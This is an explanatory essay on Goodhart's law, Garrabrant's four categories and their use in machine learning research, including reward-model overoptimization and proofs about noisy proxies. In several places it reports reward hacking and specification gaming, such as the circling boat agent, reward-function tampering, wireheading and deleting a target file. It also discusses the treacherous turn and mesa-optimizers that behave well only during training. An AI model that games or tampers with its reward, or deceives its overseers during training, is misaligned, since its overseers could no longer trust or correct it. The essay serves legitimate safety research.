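# The four categories of Goodhart's law and their use in machine learning research

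## The four categories and what they claim

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to stop tracking what people care about once they use it to guide their decisions. The British economist Charles Goodhart stated it at a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney in 1975, when he remarked that a regularity found in past data "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". In December 2017 Scott Garrabrant, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on the theory of safe AI, argued that the law covers at least four separate mechanisms. Three months later he and David Manheim turned the argument into a paper, which machine learning researchers have cited ever since. It is unclear whether the four categories changed what those researchers proved, measured or predicted, or mostly supplied names for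 results they would have reached anyway.

### Where the law came from

In the early 1970s central banks began to target the money supply. They wanted low inflation but could not set it directly, so each chose the monetary aggregate (a particular count of cash and deposits) that had moved most steadily with national income, and set a target for it. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. Goodhart (2015), in his encyclopedia entry *Goodhart's law*, grants that the oil shock and the inflation of 1973–74 would have weakened them somewhat anyway, but he was struck that the breakdown looked worst for the aggregates the banks had chosen as targets.

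Goodhart meant his law as a joke, and he says he based it on only limited observation. He contrasts it in this respect with the Lucas critique, the economist Robert Lucas's argument that people change their behaviour when policy changes, so relationships estimated under the old policy mislead under the new one. Goodhart thinks his law contains the core of that argument and goes a little further, because officials who set a target also have reasons to change their own behaviour, or ignore manipulation, so that they can report success.

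The wording most people know comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern. In *'Improving ratings'* (1997), which is about audits of British universities, she drew on the accounting scholar Keith Hoskin and wrote: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." This is easier to remember than Goodhart's version but less complete. Goodhart described a relationship between something a bank could control and something it wanted, and Strathern's sentence omits what it wanted.

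People who work on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what their designers intend, brought it back in. Much of their discussion happens on the forum LessWrong, whose reference page *Goodhart's Law* states that a proxy for something valuable fails once it comes under "optimization pressure". Its example is a Soviet factory whose managers had to meet a quota of shoes, so they made a great many tiny ones.

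V is the goal, what somebody really wants, and U is the proxy, the measurable stand-in that they optimize. The error X is the difference between them, so U = V + X. For the factory's overseers, V was useful footwear and U was the number of shoes. Optimization pressure is how hard a process selects or trains for high U. Choosing the best of a million candidates applies much more pressure than choosing the better of two. U and V are usually correlated before anyone applies pressure, which is why people choose U as the proxy.

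### Proxies in machine learning

Training a neural network means adjusting it until some number improves. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) therefore concludes that in deep learning the measure is the target by definition. Later researchers have most closely studied the case of reinforcement learning from human feedback, the technique behind the original ChatGPT. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) breaks it into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect human judgements about which of several answers is best, and train a second model, the reward model, to predict those judgements. Finally, they train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

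The reward model's score is U, and what people would want from the answer is V. Human feedback is now one of several stages developers use to finish a language model. Another common stage uses a program to check answers, such as solutions to mathematics problems, and rewards those that pass. This check is also a proxy, though usually one closer to V.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) use "overoptimization" to mean increasing U so far that V gets worse. Reward hacking is the broader term for scoring well on the stated reward in a way the designers did not want. They optimize U either by reinforcement learning, which changes the language model itself, or by best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers to the same question from the unchanged model and keeps the one with the highest U.

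To put both on one scale they use the KL divergence between the optimized system and the original model. This is the average, over the answers the new system gives, of the logarithm of how much likelier the new system makes each answer than the old one did. It is zero if nothing has changed. For best-of-n sampling a formula gives it directly:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

With a thousand samples this comes to about 5.9 nats (the nat is the natural-logarithm counterpart of the bit), and with sixty thousand it comes to about 10, so taking sixty times as many samples adds roughly four nats.

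### Regressional Goodhart

Garrabrant's earlier post, *The Three Levels of Goodhart's Curse*, has early forms of the regressional, extremal and adversarial categories but does not cover causation. He has since marked it as superseded. He added the causal category in the December 2017 version. *New paper*, his post on MIRI's blog announcing the 2018 paper, explains each of the four categories in a few lines, with an example from basketball.

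Regressional Goodhart is the simplest of the four categories. Selecting for an imperfect proxy also selects for its error. Suppose the proxy is U = V + X, where V is the true goal and X is random noise. A candidate with a very high U probably has a high V, but probably also a high X, so V will predictably be lower than U. If V and X are independent normal variables with mean zero and equal variance, the expected V given U is half of U. Statisticians call this effect regression to the mean, and decision theorists call it the optimizer's curse.

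Height is a fair proxy for basketball ability, and being tall directly helps a player. Yet the professional league's most valuable player at the time was 6'3", and a random seven-footer in his twenties would probably not be good enough to play in the league. A commenter called Unnamed gave this example under Garrabrant's post, along with the example for the extremal category.

Garrabrant thought this category the most benign of the four and also the hardest to avoid. It is benign because the candidate with the highest U is still the best bet, and the only mistake is to expect its V to be as high as its U suggests. It is hard to avoid because it appears whenever U and V are not exactly the same, which is nearly always.

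He therefore suggests finding a proxy that tracks the goal more closely. If an accurate estimate also matters, he suggests selecting with one proxy and then judging the winner by a second whose errors are independent of the first's. Machine learning researchers routinely do this when they hold back some of their data for testing.

*Embedded Agency* (2019), an essay by Abram Demski and Garrabrant on agents that are part of the world they reason about, offers a more ambitious fix. It replaces the raw score with a Bayes estimate, the expected value of V given U and whatever is known about the noise. Sometimes this even improves the choice. Suppose V is normal with mean 0 and variance 1, and U equals V plus ten or minus ten with even odds. A candidate who scores 10.2 then almost certainly has a V of 0.2, while one who scores −8.5 almost certainly has a V of 1.5. The raw score favors the first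 candidate, but the Bayes estimate correctly favors the second. Demski and Garrabrant note that the calculation is often infeasible and that it can be trusted only if its assumptions contain something close to the truth.

### Extremal Goodhart

In the second mechanism, optimization reaches unusual states, where the relation between U and V observed in ordinary states may not hold. Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record, was 8'11" because of a pituitary disorder. He needed leg braces to walk and would have struggled to play basketball at all. A regression line fitted to the heights and abilities of ordinary players would have put him among the greats.

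In Garrabrant's toy version, from the three-level post, U is an integer from 0 to 1,000, each equally likely, and V equals U, except that V is 0 when U is 1,000. The correlation between the two is about 0.994, so U will look like an excellent proxy for V in a random sample. But maximizing U selects 1,000, the only value where the two differ and where V is 0.

In his other example, the failure is more gradual. U and V are positively correlated normal variables, restricted to points inside a large circle around the origin. If we draw points at random and keep the one with the highest U, V at first improves along with U as the number of draws grows. With enough draws, though, the boundary matters more than the correlation, and the selected point approaches the rightmost edge of the circle, where U is at its maximum and V is zero.

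This is worse than the regressional case because stronger selection makes the outcome worse, rather than only less good than expected. Demski and Garrabrant also stress that tests under weak optimization may give no warning. Garrabrant counted much of overfitting as a special case, since an overfitted model fits its training data too closely and then fails on new data.

He proposed two ways to stop short of the extremes. Regularization adds a penalty for moving too far from familiar cases. In training from human feedback, the usual penalty is on KL divergence, which Lambert covers under the heading of regularization. Quantilization, which Jessica Taylor introduced in 2015, is more formal. It starts from a distribution of actions that is trustworthy on average, meaning that its mean error is at most c. It then discards all but the top fraction f by proxy score and picks at random from the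 rest.

In the worst case, all of the error sits inside that top fraction, so the expected overestimate is at most c/f. If c is 0.1, keeping the top tenth caps it at 1, and keeping the top hundredth caps it at 10. *Embedded Agency* acknowledges that this guarantee leaves open where the trusted distribution comes from, how to estimate c, and what stops a user from lowering f a little further each time because performance seems to improve.

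### Causal Goodhart

In causal Goodhart, the proxy U correlates with the goal V because V causes U or because a third factor causes both. Raising U by a route that bypasses V leaves V unchanged. Garrabrant's example is a person who wants to be taller, notices that tall people are good at basketball, and takes up basketball. Height is the goal this time, and basketball skill is the proxy. Demski and Garrabrant use the example of someone who carries an umbrella to make it rain.

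These examples sound silly, as Garrabrant acknowledged. People mostly avoid such naive errors, and the most realistic human case he could offer, with some doubt, was a man who stays away from doctors because not hearing bad news is correlated with being healthy. He could not think of a good example for AI. He wrote that most systems did not act in environments where the problem would arise, and that it was easy to avoid when they did. That was in 2017, before there were language model agents that run code and edit files, sometimes including the files that determine their score.

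His test for distinguishing this mechanism from the other three is whether it disappears when one only selects a case with high U, instead of acting to raise U. Selecting this way is also the first remedy. Where it is not enough, the second is to infer the causal structure with statistical methods before acting on the proxy.

### Adversarial Goodhart

The last mechanism requires another agent with its own goal, W, which competes with V for the same resources. If the agent knows that somebody selects on U, it has a reason to make high U coincide with high W. For example, aspiring professional basketball players lie about their height. One of Unnamed's comments describes a college player who grows his hair upward before the scouts measure him. The three-level post describes a programmer whose employer rewards lines of code, so he writes a script that generates useless lines and takes the rest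 of the day off.

An adversary can exploit the extremal mechanism. Selection will pick the cases with extreme values of U, so the adversary needs to control only those few cases rather than corrupt the proxy everywhere.

Garrabrant placed the treacherous turn, one of the central fears about advanced AI, in this category. In that scenario, V is the system doing what people want indefinitely, U is the system doing what they want during training, while it is too weak to take over, and W is the system's own goal. The adversary does not have to come from outside. Demski and Garrabrant point out that a search through a rich enough space of programs will find some that behave strategically.

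He admitted that he had very few remedies. Keeping the metric secret works on employees but probably not on something much cleverer than its overseers. His other idea was to choose a proxy so simple, and optimize it so hard, that no adversary can add anything of its own to the winning plan. He said this was a bad plan but the only one he had.

### What the 2018 paper changed

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) keeps the four names but defines the categories more precisely. In its definition of selection, a regulator (whoever uses the metric) keeps only the states in which U exceeds a threshold c. Raising c increases the optimization pressure. Each category then describes what happens to V among the remaining states.

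They then divide three of the four categories. Extremal Goodhart becomes two problems. In model insufficiency, the relation between U and V learned from ordinary cases is roughly right for those cases, but selection moves to cases where the approximation is bad. In a change of regime, the relation itself is different beyond some point. Wadlow belongs to the second kind, since his height came from a disorder rather than ordinary growth. A richer model of the same data can fix the first problem, but fixing the second requires data from beyond the point where the relation changes.

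Causal Goodhart becomes three, which basketball can again illustrate:

- **Shared cause.** Practice improves both a player's free throws and his passing. A coach who judges passing by free throws, and then drills nothing but free throws, raises U by a path that does not run through V.
- **Intermediary.** Skill earns a player more minutes on court, and more minutes mean more points over a season. Give a weak player the minutes and his points go up, though his skill has not.
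- **Metric manipulation.** Somebody alters the score sheet.

In the adversarial category, the paper separates misalignment from cobra effects. In misalignment, agents already have their own aims and act knowing that the regulator will select on U. In a cobra effect, the regulator creates the problem by offering an incentive. The name comes from a story about a colonial bounty on dead cobras that led people to breed them, and the economist Horst Siebert used it as a book title in 2001. In both cases, the agents do damage through the mechanisms already described, by making the noise worse, pushing the system into extreme states, or intervening on the causes, so adversarial Goodhart is less a fourth statistical effect than the other three brought about by other agents.

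A cleaner division, which cuts across the subcategories, is between selection and intervention. Regressional and extremal Goodhart need only selection, in which the regulator discards states with low U without changing how any state arose. The relevant quantity is the conditional expectation E[V | U > c], which anyone can estimate with enough data from the region where U > c. Causal Goodhart needs intervention, an action that makes U high. The relevant quantity is then E[V | do(U = u)], where "do" is statisticians' notation for setting a variable by hand. In general, this quantity can't be determined from observational data alone, however much there is.

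Best-of-n sampling is selection in this strict sense, so by Garrabrant's test it cannot produce causal Goodhart. Reinforcement learning is harder to classify. It changes the model that writes the answers, which looks like intervention, but one can also describe training as a search among possible models. Garrabrant treated choosing between algorithms by their test results as a safe case of selection. The definitions do not determine which description fits, so anyone applying the distinction to a trained model has to decide.

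Manheim and Garrabrant say that the mechanisms often occur together. Garrabrant had earlier told a commenter that the extremal kind can never be fully separated from the regressional kind, because the regressional kind is always present. They also note that their categories do not match Goodhart's original discussion. This is a reasonable retreat from Garrabrant's 2017 post, which named the adversarial kind as the main mechanism behind the original law. The banks Goodhart discussed intervened in an economy full of people who responded, and he had no particular mechanism in mind.

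The paper's claims are modest. Its conclusion, which MIRI reprints, describes the dynamics as "hopefully useful to explain many situations of interest" in policy, machine learning and alignment. The simple models show that each mechanism can produce a failure, but not how often it does or how large the resulting loss is.

The closest thing to a prediction came a year later in *Embedded Agency*, where Demski and Garrabrant suggest that the four categories tend to appear at successively higher levels of optimization: regressional first, then causal, extremal and finally adversarial. They offer this as a rough rule, without data. A researcher who could tell the mechanisms apart could test it by increasing optimization pressure in steps and checking whether they appear in that order.

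### Three grades of uptake

Later authors have used the taxonomy to very different degrees, which a citation count does not distinguish. The lowest degree is a bare citation, where an author mentions Goodhart's law and cites Manheim and Garrabrant, though Strathern would have served as well. The next is a label, where an author reaches a result by other means and then says which of the four categories it belongs to. The label can help readers connect one finding with another, but the result would be the same without it. The highest is working use, where an author uses a category to form a hypothesis, set the assumptions of a proof, decide what to measure, or choose a remedy to try. A use counts as working use if removing the category would require changing more than the wording.

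The test is imperfect. Papers rarely record where an idea came from, so a category may have guided work that doesn't mention it. Authors also sometimes present something they noticed afterwards as if it had been their hypothesis from the start.

One paper can also use the categories in more than one way. Gao and colleagues open with Strathern's wording and don't mention the categories. Near the end they discuss their finished measurements under the four headings, which is labelling, since the experiment did not depend on the categories. But the same discussion includes an inference that does depend on one of them. They write regressional Goodhart as a formula and derive from it that, if this were the only mechanism and the noise behaved as assumed, V could never fall while U rose. In their measurements V does fall while U rises, so they conclude that either the noise is of a different kind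 or a second mechanism is present.

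## Sorting known AI failures into the categories

Some early work used the four categories to sort AI failures that researchers already knew about. This work included no new data, so the sorting is useful only if it separates cases that need different remedies or leads to a claim that others could check.

### Krakovna and Kumar's mapping

Krakovna and Kumar (2019), in *Classifying specification problems as variants of Goodhart's Law*, made the most thorough attempt to sort known failures into the categories. They wanted to connect the categories to a scheme that DeepMind's safety team had published in 2018. The part of that scheme on specification, meaning how designers define a system's purpose, distinguishes three versions of the objective. The ideal specification is a perfect description of what the designer wants. The design specification is the objective the designer states, such as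 a reward function. The revealed specification is the objective an observer would infer from the system's behaviour.

Krakovna and Kumar started with the idea that gaps between the ideal and design specifications are regressional or extremal, and gaps between the design and revealed specifications are causal. They added two more specifications because three were too few to separate regressional gaps from extremal ones. The model specification is the best proxy available within a chosen formalism, for example the best reward function anyone could write over a given set of states. The implementation specification is what the computer runs, including the bugs.

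| Gap | What goes wrong | Category |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal to model | The formalism cannot express the goal exactly | Regressional |
| Model to design | The designer states a worse proxy than the formalism allows | Extremal |
| Design to implementation | The running system has flaws that let an agent tamper with its reward | Causal |
| Implementation to revealed | The agent behaves badly for other reasons, such as unsafe exploration | None |

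Krakovna and Kumar's extremal cases include a boat race in the computer game Coast Runners. The designers wanted an agent to finish the race quickly (V) and rewarded it for hitting green blocks along the course (U). The agent learned to go in circles and hit the same blocks over and over. In Krakovna and Kumar's analysis, following the course was only a local maximum of U, not the global maximum the designers expected. Small departures from the course lower the score, but circling raises it. They call this extremal Goodhart by change of regime because U tracks V among ordinary ways of racing but not outside them.

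In the other extremal case, a robot is rewarded only for reaching the far side of a room with a vase in the way. Going around the vase, as intended, earns the top score, but so does going through it, because U does not depend on whether the vase breaks. Many behaviours therefore tie for the highest U, and most of them are not the best by V. Because the proxy leaves out something that matters, Krakovna and Kumar call this extremal Goodhart by model insufficiency.

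The vase example fits its category less well than the boat example does. Manheim and Garrabrant describe model insufficiency as selection pushing the system away from the region where an approximation works, but a clumsy robot could break the vase under hardly any optimization pressure.

The example of causal Goodhart is a simulated environment called Rocks and Diamonds, where V is the number of diamonds the agent delivers to a goal area. The agent can also change the reward function so that it rewards rocks, which raises the agent's reward, U, without changing V. The causal diagram is V → U ← Z, where Z is anything else that affects U. In this example Z is the reward function's parameters, but in other cases it could be the human feedback data, the agent's observations or the state of a shutdown button.

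The boat also fits this diagram, since hitting the same blocks repeatedly raises U by a route that bypasses V. The chain of specifications separates the two cases, and the Goodhart category only labels them. The boat pursues the objective exactly as its designers stated it, whereas the agent in Rocks and Diamonds exploits something in the running system that is not part of the stated objective.

Krakovna and Kumar are unsure that the model specification separates regressional from extremal Goodhart, because a badly chosen formalism could systematically miss the goal and so produce extremal effects. More seriously, they could not place adversarial Goodhart in the mapping. An adversary can exploit any difference between U and V, so adversarial effects can occur anywhere between the ideal and implementation specifications.

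They ran into something similar with mesa-optimization, where training produces a model that itself optimizes for some objective, possibly not the one its designers intended. In an update to the post they put this in the last gap, since it can happen even if the implementation matches the ideal. But they add that if we treat the learned optimizer as a system with its own specification, it can show any of the four effects:

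- Its objective may be nearly the intended one (regressional).
- It may produce the intended results only as a by-product (extremal).
- It may pursue the intended objective as a means to its own (causal).
- It may behave well only to get through training (adversarial).

The posts that link to Krakovna and Kumar are mostly annual reviews, newsletters, grant and hiring announcements, and introductions to the field. People evidently found the mapping helpful for orientation.

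### Where wireheading belongs

Demski and Garrabrant use the categories differently in *Embedded Agency*. In part of the essay, they ask how an agent could hand its goals to a more capable successor, and they use each category to connect that question to an open problem in the theory of agents.

Regressional and extremal Goodhart lead to the question of whether an agent's prior beliefs include anything close to the truth. The extremal case is harder because the agent has to judge proposals that it has heavily optimized to look good to that same prior. Causal Goodhart leads to counterfactuals, since avoiding it requires knowing what would happen if the agent acted otherwise. Adversarial Goodhart leads to the problem of subsystems with their own aims. The causal category supplies a step in the essay's argument about delegation, so the essay does use the categories in its reasoning, though the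 result is a list of research questions.

The same essay does not settle which category wireheading belongs in. In wireheading, an agent takes control of its own reward. Suppose programmers press a button whenever the agent does something they like. A capable enough agent will find that seizing the button earns more reward than working out what the programmers want. Krakovna and Kumar classify this as causal Goodhart. Demski and Garrabrant see a case for causal, because seizing the button breaks the link between reward and good behaviour, and a case for extremal, because only the highest-scoring actions interfere with the button. They allow that it might also be a fifth type or something else. Garrabrant invented the categories, so if he cannot place a failure this central to AI safety, other people will probably not agree on where it goes either.

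Demski and Garrabrant are most interested in a remedy that Daniel Dewey proposed in 2011, which doesn't come from the categories. An agent would use its current evaluation procedure to score each plan's predicted outcome, instead of predicting what reward it will later receive. A plan to seize the button then scores badly, because the current procedure gives that outcome a low value. Somebody still has to specify the procedure, and such an agent might also change people's preferences to make them easier to satisfy. Demski and Garrabrant imagine it giving people a drug that makes them care only about the drug.

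### Failures that need more than one agent

In a September 2018 draft, *(Some?) Possible Multi-Agent Goodhart Interactions*, Manheim called the existing entry for the adversarial category an "insufficient bullet point" and proposed five failure modes to fill it out. *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (Manheim, 2018) gives simple models for most of them.

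In accidental steering, several agents together push a system into a state that none would have reached alone. In one of Manheim's models, each agent raises its own variable, and all of them receive the same payoff, V. V equals the total of the variables until the total crosses a threshold, after which V is minus the total. Suppose there are four agents and the threshold is 10. If each sets its variable to 2, V is 8, but if each sets it to 3, V is −12. No agent can see the others' variables, so none knows when to stop. Manheim compares this to overfishing across several regions. He also mentions two pricing programs on Amazon that reacted to each other until a biology book was listed at tens of millions of dollars.

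Adversarial optimization is closer to the original category. Manheim adapts a model from his paper with Garrabrant in which an attacker exploits someone else's selection. The victim selects on U = V + X, where X is the usual error. The attacker has its own goal W and selects for high values of W × X. If X averages zero and is independent of W, this product is useless as a guide to W across all states, because X is negative as often as it is positive. But the victim keeps only states with high U, where X tends to be positive, so among those states a high product goes with a high W. Manheim calls the attacker's metric "purely parasitic" because it works only when the victim is selecting. His real-world example is Enron, which knew the rules of the electricity pricing system and legally manipulated prices by timing its maintenance to suit them.

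The other three modes are coordination failure, in which agents with compatible goals waste resources by competing; input spoofing and filtering, in which an opponent plants false evidence or hides true evidence; and goal co-option, in which an opponent directly changes the victim's reward function, labels or outputs. Unlike the others, coordination failure needs no gap between U and V. In Manheim's models, agents overspend on capturing a fixed resource even if they share the same goal, and this can happen when every agent measures its goal perfectly. He notes that economists already study problems of this kind.

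Quantilizers, which choose at random among the better actions, can help stop an agent from overoptimizing by accident or exploiting others. Manheim argues, though only briefly, that they do not protect the agent from others that exploit it or from failures that arise through interaction. The threshold model supports his point about interaction, because limiting each agent does not guarantee a safe total. If four agents each take 3 when they could have taken 10, all of them are optimizing mildly, but their total still exceeds the threshold.

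This matters more now than in 2018. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an increase in real-world interactions between AI agents as imminent and says it is still very uncertain what this will look like at scale.

### Objections from the forum

A LessWrong post, *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, raises three objections to the categories themselves.

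One objection is that regressional Goodhart isn't an instance of Goodhart's law, because the measure doesn't break down when people select on it. Suppose players' average ability rises with height across the whole range, and nothing else goes wrong. Choosing by height will miss the best player, but height was an imperfect measure before anyone selected on it, and it is no worse among the very tall. The example shows only that optimizing an imperfect measure gives imperfect results, which people already knew.

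This seems right for the standard example, where the expected V is half of U whether U is 2 or 6. The expected shortfall grows from 1 to 3, but the relationship between U and V stays the same. Manheim and Garrabrant define a Goodhart effect as one in which optimization causes "a collapse of the statistical relationship" between goal and proxy, so this case barely qualifies by their own definition. The correlation coefficient does fall among cases with high U. The post's author mentions this but doubts that Garrabrant had it in mind, and would rather count only losses beyond what the imperfect correlation makes unavoidable, which would leave three categories.

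Adversarial Goodhart has been criticized as too broad. The post's author came to favor keeping the category but wanted to divide it. One proposal separates rewards that are highest for the wrong behavior from rewards that are highest for the right behavior but whose local incentives lead the agent away from it. The post describes an agent learning to navigate a room. Walking out of bounds ended the episode without a penalty, and staying inside mostly earned negative reward, so the agent learned to leave as quickly as it could.

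The last objection is that the categories use different kinds of definition. Regressional, extremal and perhaps causal Goodhart are defined statistically, while adversarial Goodhart requires another agent. This makes it very hard to show that the categories don't overlap or that they cover every case. By the time of the post, the author had mostly accepted this, reasoning that nobody could realistically do better. Still, the difference explains why Krakovna and Kumar could not fit adversarial Goodhart into their chain, since they were trying to place it beside three mechanisms that an adversary can use.

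Manheim replied in the comments, mostly by suggesting further reading. He said that the 2018 paper had been clear that the adversarial category needed more work, and that he had argued in his multiparty paper that every multi-agent failure is really one of the single-agent failures, caused by misaligned goals or poor coordination. He also wrote that he had been "less successful than I hoped at cutting through the confusion". On regressional Goodhart, he pointed to a partly finished series of posts about selection and control, which he thought might clarify how it differs from extremal Goodhart. He conceded much of the complaint about breadth but did not directly answer the objection to regressional Goodhart.

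The post also suggests trying to fit every example from a large collection into the taxonomy. Krakovna had already been compiling a suitable list of AI systems that satisfied their stated objectives in unintended ways, and it had about 60 entries by April 2020. If several people sorted the list independently, their level of disagreement would measure how well the categories work.

### Structure, function and randomness

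Mateusz, in *Goodhart Typology via Structure, Function, and Randomness Distributions*, tried in March 2025 to describe every Goodhart problem in one vocabulary, based on a colleague's ideas. The premise is that all of these problems come from mistaken beliefs about cause and effect. Somebody acts on an intervention variable, which affects a target, which in turn affects a measurement. Each variable is a function of its causes plus a random term of its own, so there are three things to get wrong:

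- **Structure** is which variables affect which. Drug developers have aimed at the amyloid plaques found in Alzheimer's disease, but these may be a symptom and not a cause.
- **Function** is the form of the relationship. Biologists once expected an animal's metabolic rate to grow with the 2/3 power of its mass, but the observed power is about 3/4.
- **Randomness** is the distribution of the random terms. People who underestimate how often very severe accidents happen will prepare badly for them.

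A belief can also be mistaken in three ways: it was wrong from the start, it went out of date, or the person's own action made it wrong. Together these give nine kinds of failure. Since all nine use the same terms, the typology avoids the objection about mixed definitions.

Mateusz translates the original categories less successfully. He treats causal Goodhart as an error of structure, extremal as an error of function, and adversarial as a case where the environment has changed since the agent learned about it. He describes regressional Goodhart as a direct connection from the intervention to the measurement that bypasses the target. But Garrabrant uses "causal Goodhart" for raising the measurement by a route that bypasses the target. Garrabrant's regressional category requires only noise and selection, not an intervention.

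The typology is also broad enough to cover every false belief about how one thing depends on another. That includes Goodhart's law, but also many errors that don't involve optimizing a proxy, such as the belief, before Kepler, that planets move in circles, which the typology lists as a functional error. Mateusz leaves reward hacking for further work. A commenter asked for real data, such as language models that improve on a benchmark published before their training but not on one published afterwards.

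### Predictions and remedies

Manheim came closest to making predictions from the categories. His March 2018 post, *Non-Adversarial Goodhart and AI Risks*, draws six conclusions. He described four as restatements of what people in AI safety already understood, and the other two concern causal Goodhart.

He expected causal mistakes to appear when systems were fully deployed, not in limited tests. He reasoned that people normally use their own understanding of cause and effect to choose which actions a system may take, and that test environments are simple and well specified. A system that can act freely in a complicated world has neither protection. He had in mind cases like a campaign against crop-eating birds, which backfires because the birds also eat other pests.

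Whether he was right depends on what counts as causal Goodhart. In the multiparty paper later that year, Manheim himself cites a system that deleted the file containing the target output it was supposed to match. Under the 2018 definitions, this is metric manipulation, one of the three kinds of causal Goodhart, and it happened in a limited test. The prediction holds if it covers only unforeseen side effects, as with the birds, but then it doesn't cover tampering, the kind of causal Goodhart that Krakovna and Kumar discuss.

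He also concluded that impact minimization, which penalizes a system for changing the world too much, probably won't fix causal mistakes, because a system with a faulty model of its actions' effects will use the same model to estimate its impact. This conclusion does follow from the category, and it is specific enough to test. To get around the problem, a commenter suggested penalizing predicted changes in the causal structure itself, even if the predictions are wrong. Manheim doubted that this could work, given how complex causal structures can be.

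Krakovna and Kumar also match remedies to the categories. For problems like the boat and the vase, they recommend taking the proxy less literally. Quantilization does this by adding randomness, inverse reward design by treating the stated reward as unreliable in unfamiliar situations, and impact measures by adding a term for preferences the designer left out. For tampering, they recommend changing the causal diagram so that the agent has no incentive to tamper, for example by having it choose actions that an overseer would approve of. They present all of these as current solutions, so the mapping adds no new ones.

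The arrangement isn't strict either, because a remedy listed under extremal Goodhart can also give some protection against causal Goodhart. Suppose one action in a million in a trusted distribution is tampering. A quantilizer that picks at random from the top hundredth of that distribution has at most a one in ten thousand chance of tampering, even if all tampering earns a top score.

Krakovna and Kumar list the remedies for the two kinds of extremal Goodhart together, but they could have recommended a different fix for each. Under their classification, the designer of the vase robot should add the missing variable, and the designer of the boat race should look at unusual ways of playing.

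*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) discusses both the boat race and reward tampering without using the four categories. It traces the boat's behaviour to reward shaping, which means rewarding an agent for progress along the way as well as for the final result. Shaping can change which strategy is best unless the shaping rewards are "potential-based". In the simplest version, the agent earns reward for moving to a better position and loses the same amount for moving back, so a boat that returns to where it started gains nothing. A designer can use this explanation to rewrite the reward, whereas classifying the boat race as extremal suggests only a general distrust of the proxy in unfamiliar situations.

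## Proofs about noisy proxies

Regressional Goodhart is the easiest of the four categories to express mathematically, since it involves only the true value V, the error X and their sum, the proxy U. Several groups have used this model to work out what happens to V under very strong selection on U. The result depends mainly on how often X takes extreme values and whether X is independent of V.

### Normal errors

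Gao and colleagues prove the basic result in an appendix. If V and X are independent and both follow normal distributions, the expected goal for a case with proxy score u is

E[V | U = u] = E[V] + (u − E[V] − E[X]) × Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(X))

Suppose V and the error both have mean zero and V has variance 1. A case that scores 4 on U then has an expected V of 2 if the error also has variance 1, and 3.2 if the error has variance 0.25. On average, V and the error contribute to the score in proportion to their variances, so error makes up half of the score in the first case and a fifth in the second.

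Because V and U are jointly normal, the expected value of V given U is a linear function of U. Its slope is Var(V)/Var(U), which is positive, so expected V always rises with U. Explaining the fall in V that Gao and colleagues measured therefore requires a different kind of noise or a second mechanism.

They also prove an approximate version for errors that are not normal but stay close to their mean. This version does not cover Demski and Garrabrant's example, where the error stays within fixed limits, but ones so wide compared with the spread of V that a higher score could mean a lower V.

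### Heavy-tailed errors

Thomas and Kwa (2023), in *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, considered a different kind of noise. They say they are studying regressional Goodhart and refer readers to Garrabrant's taxonomy for the other kinds. One of them later explained in a comment that this choice had led them to assume that V and X are independent, and that other researchers had already formalized the extremal case. This is a working use because the category determined an assumption of the proof.

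The result depends on the tails of the distributions. Under a normal distribution, extreme values become rare very quickly. Fewer than 1% of values at least four standard deviations above the mean are at least five above it. Suppose V and X are standard normal and add up to 6. A split of 3 and 3 is about 8,000 times as likely as a split of 6 and 0, so a high score usually means a fairly high V.

Suppose that V and the error each have a heavy-tailed distribution whose density falls off like e^(−√x), and that they add up to 100. A split of 100 and 0 is then about 60 times as likely as a split of 50 and 50. An extreme sum almost always comes from one extreme part. If the error has the heavier tail, the extreme part is the error, and V is about what it would have been without any selection.

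*Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart*, their technical follow-up, gives the exact conditions under which E[V | U ≥ t] approaches E[V], the average without any optimization, as the threshold t goes to infinity. V must have a finite mean. X must be subexponential, which is slightly stronger than heavy-tailed and holds for log-normal and power-law errors. The tail of V must also be lighter than the tail of X by more than a linear factor.

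Learning that U is at least t multiplies the odds that V is 1 rather than 0 by P(X ≥ t − 1)/P(X ≥ t). If P(X ≥ x) falls like 1/x³, this ratio is 1.37 when t is 10, 1.03 when t is 100 and 1.003 when t is 1,000, so a very high score gives almost no information about V. With a standard normal error, the ratio is about 15,000 when t is 10, and it keeps growing as t increases. Most of the proof consists of checking that unusually large or small values of V don't invalidate this comparison.

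The follow-up also proves a converse. As t rises, expected V grows without limit if V has no upper limit and P(X ≥ t + 1)/P(X ≥ t) goes to zero, as it does for normal errors. This extends what Gao and colleagues found, because V need not be normal and X can have any sufficiently light tail.

With heavy-tailed error, the average of V typically rises under mild selection and then falls back as selection gets stronger. Regressional Goodhart can therefore produce a rise and fall without another mechanism. It cannot push the average below its starting value, because for any fixed value x of the error, selecting U ≥ t means selecting V ≥ t − x, which can only raise the average of V or leave it unchanged. "Catastrophic" here means that the whole gain disappears. The word follows "catastrophic forgetting", the standard term for a network completely losing an old skill when it learns a new one.

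### Penalties on KL divergence

Developers who train on human feedback usually maximize E[U] − β × KL, where β is the weight of the KL penalty, rather than apply a threshold. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) ask whether this penalty protects V from errors in the reward model.

Their first theorem shows that, for any heavy-tailed distribution of rewards with a finite mean, another distribution can have an arbitrarily high mean while its KL divergence from the original is arbitrarily small. The new distribution does this by making extreme rewards slightly more common. Suppose the starting model's reward exceeds x with probability 1/x³, and a new model gives the same answers except that one in 10,000 earns a reward above a million. This raises the average reward by more than 100, with a KL divergence of about 0.003 nats. Choosing the better of two answers from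 the starting model produces a divergence of about 0.19 nats, some sixty times as much.

Light-tailed rewards do not allow this. If the rewards follow a standard normal distribution, raising the average by 100 costs at least 5,000 nats.

Kwa and colleagues then show that a language model could in principle follow such a strategy, because the reward depends only on the finished text and the model can make any text more or less likely. If V is light-tailed, a tiny KL divergence also keeps average V close to its starting value. A model can therefore have an enormous average reward and almost no KL penalty, while its answers are no better than the starting model's.

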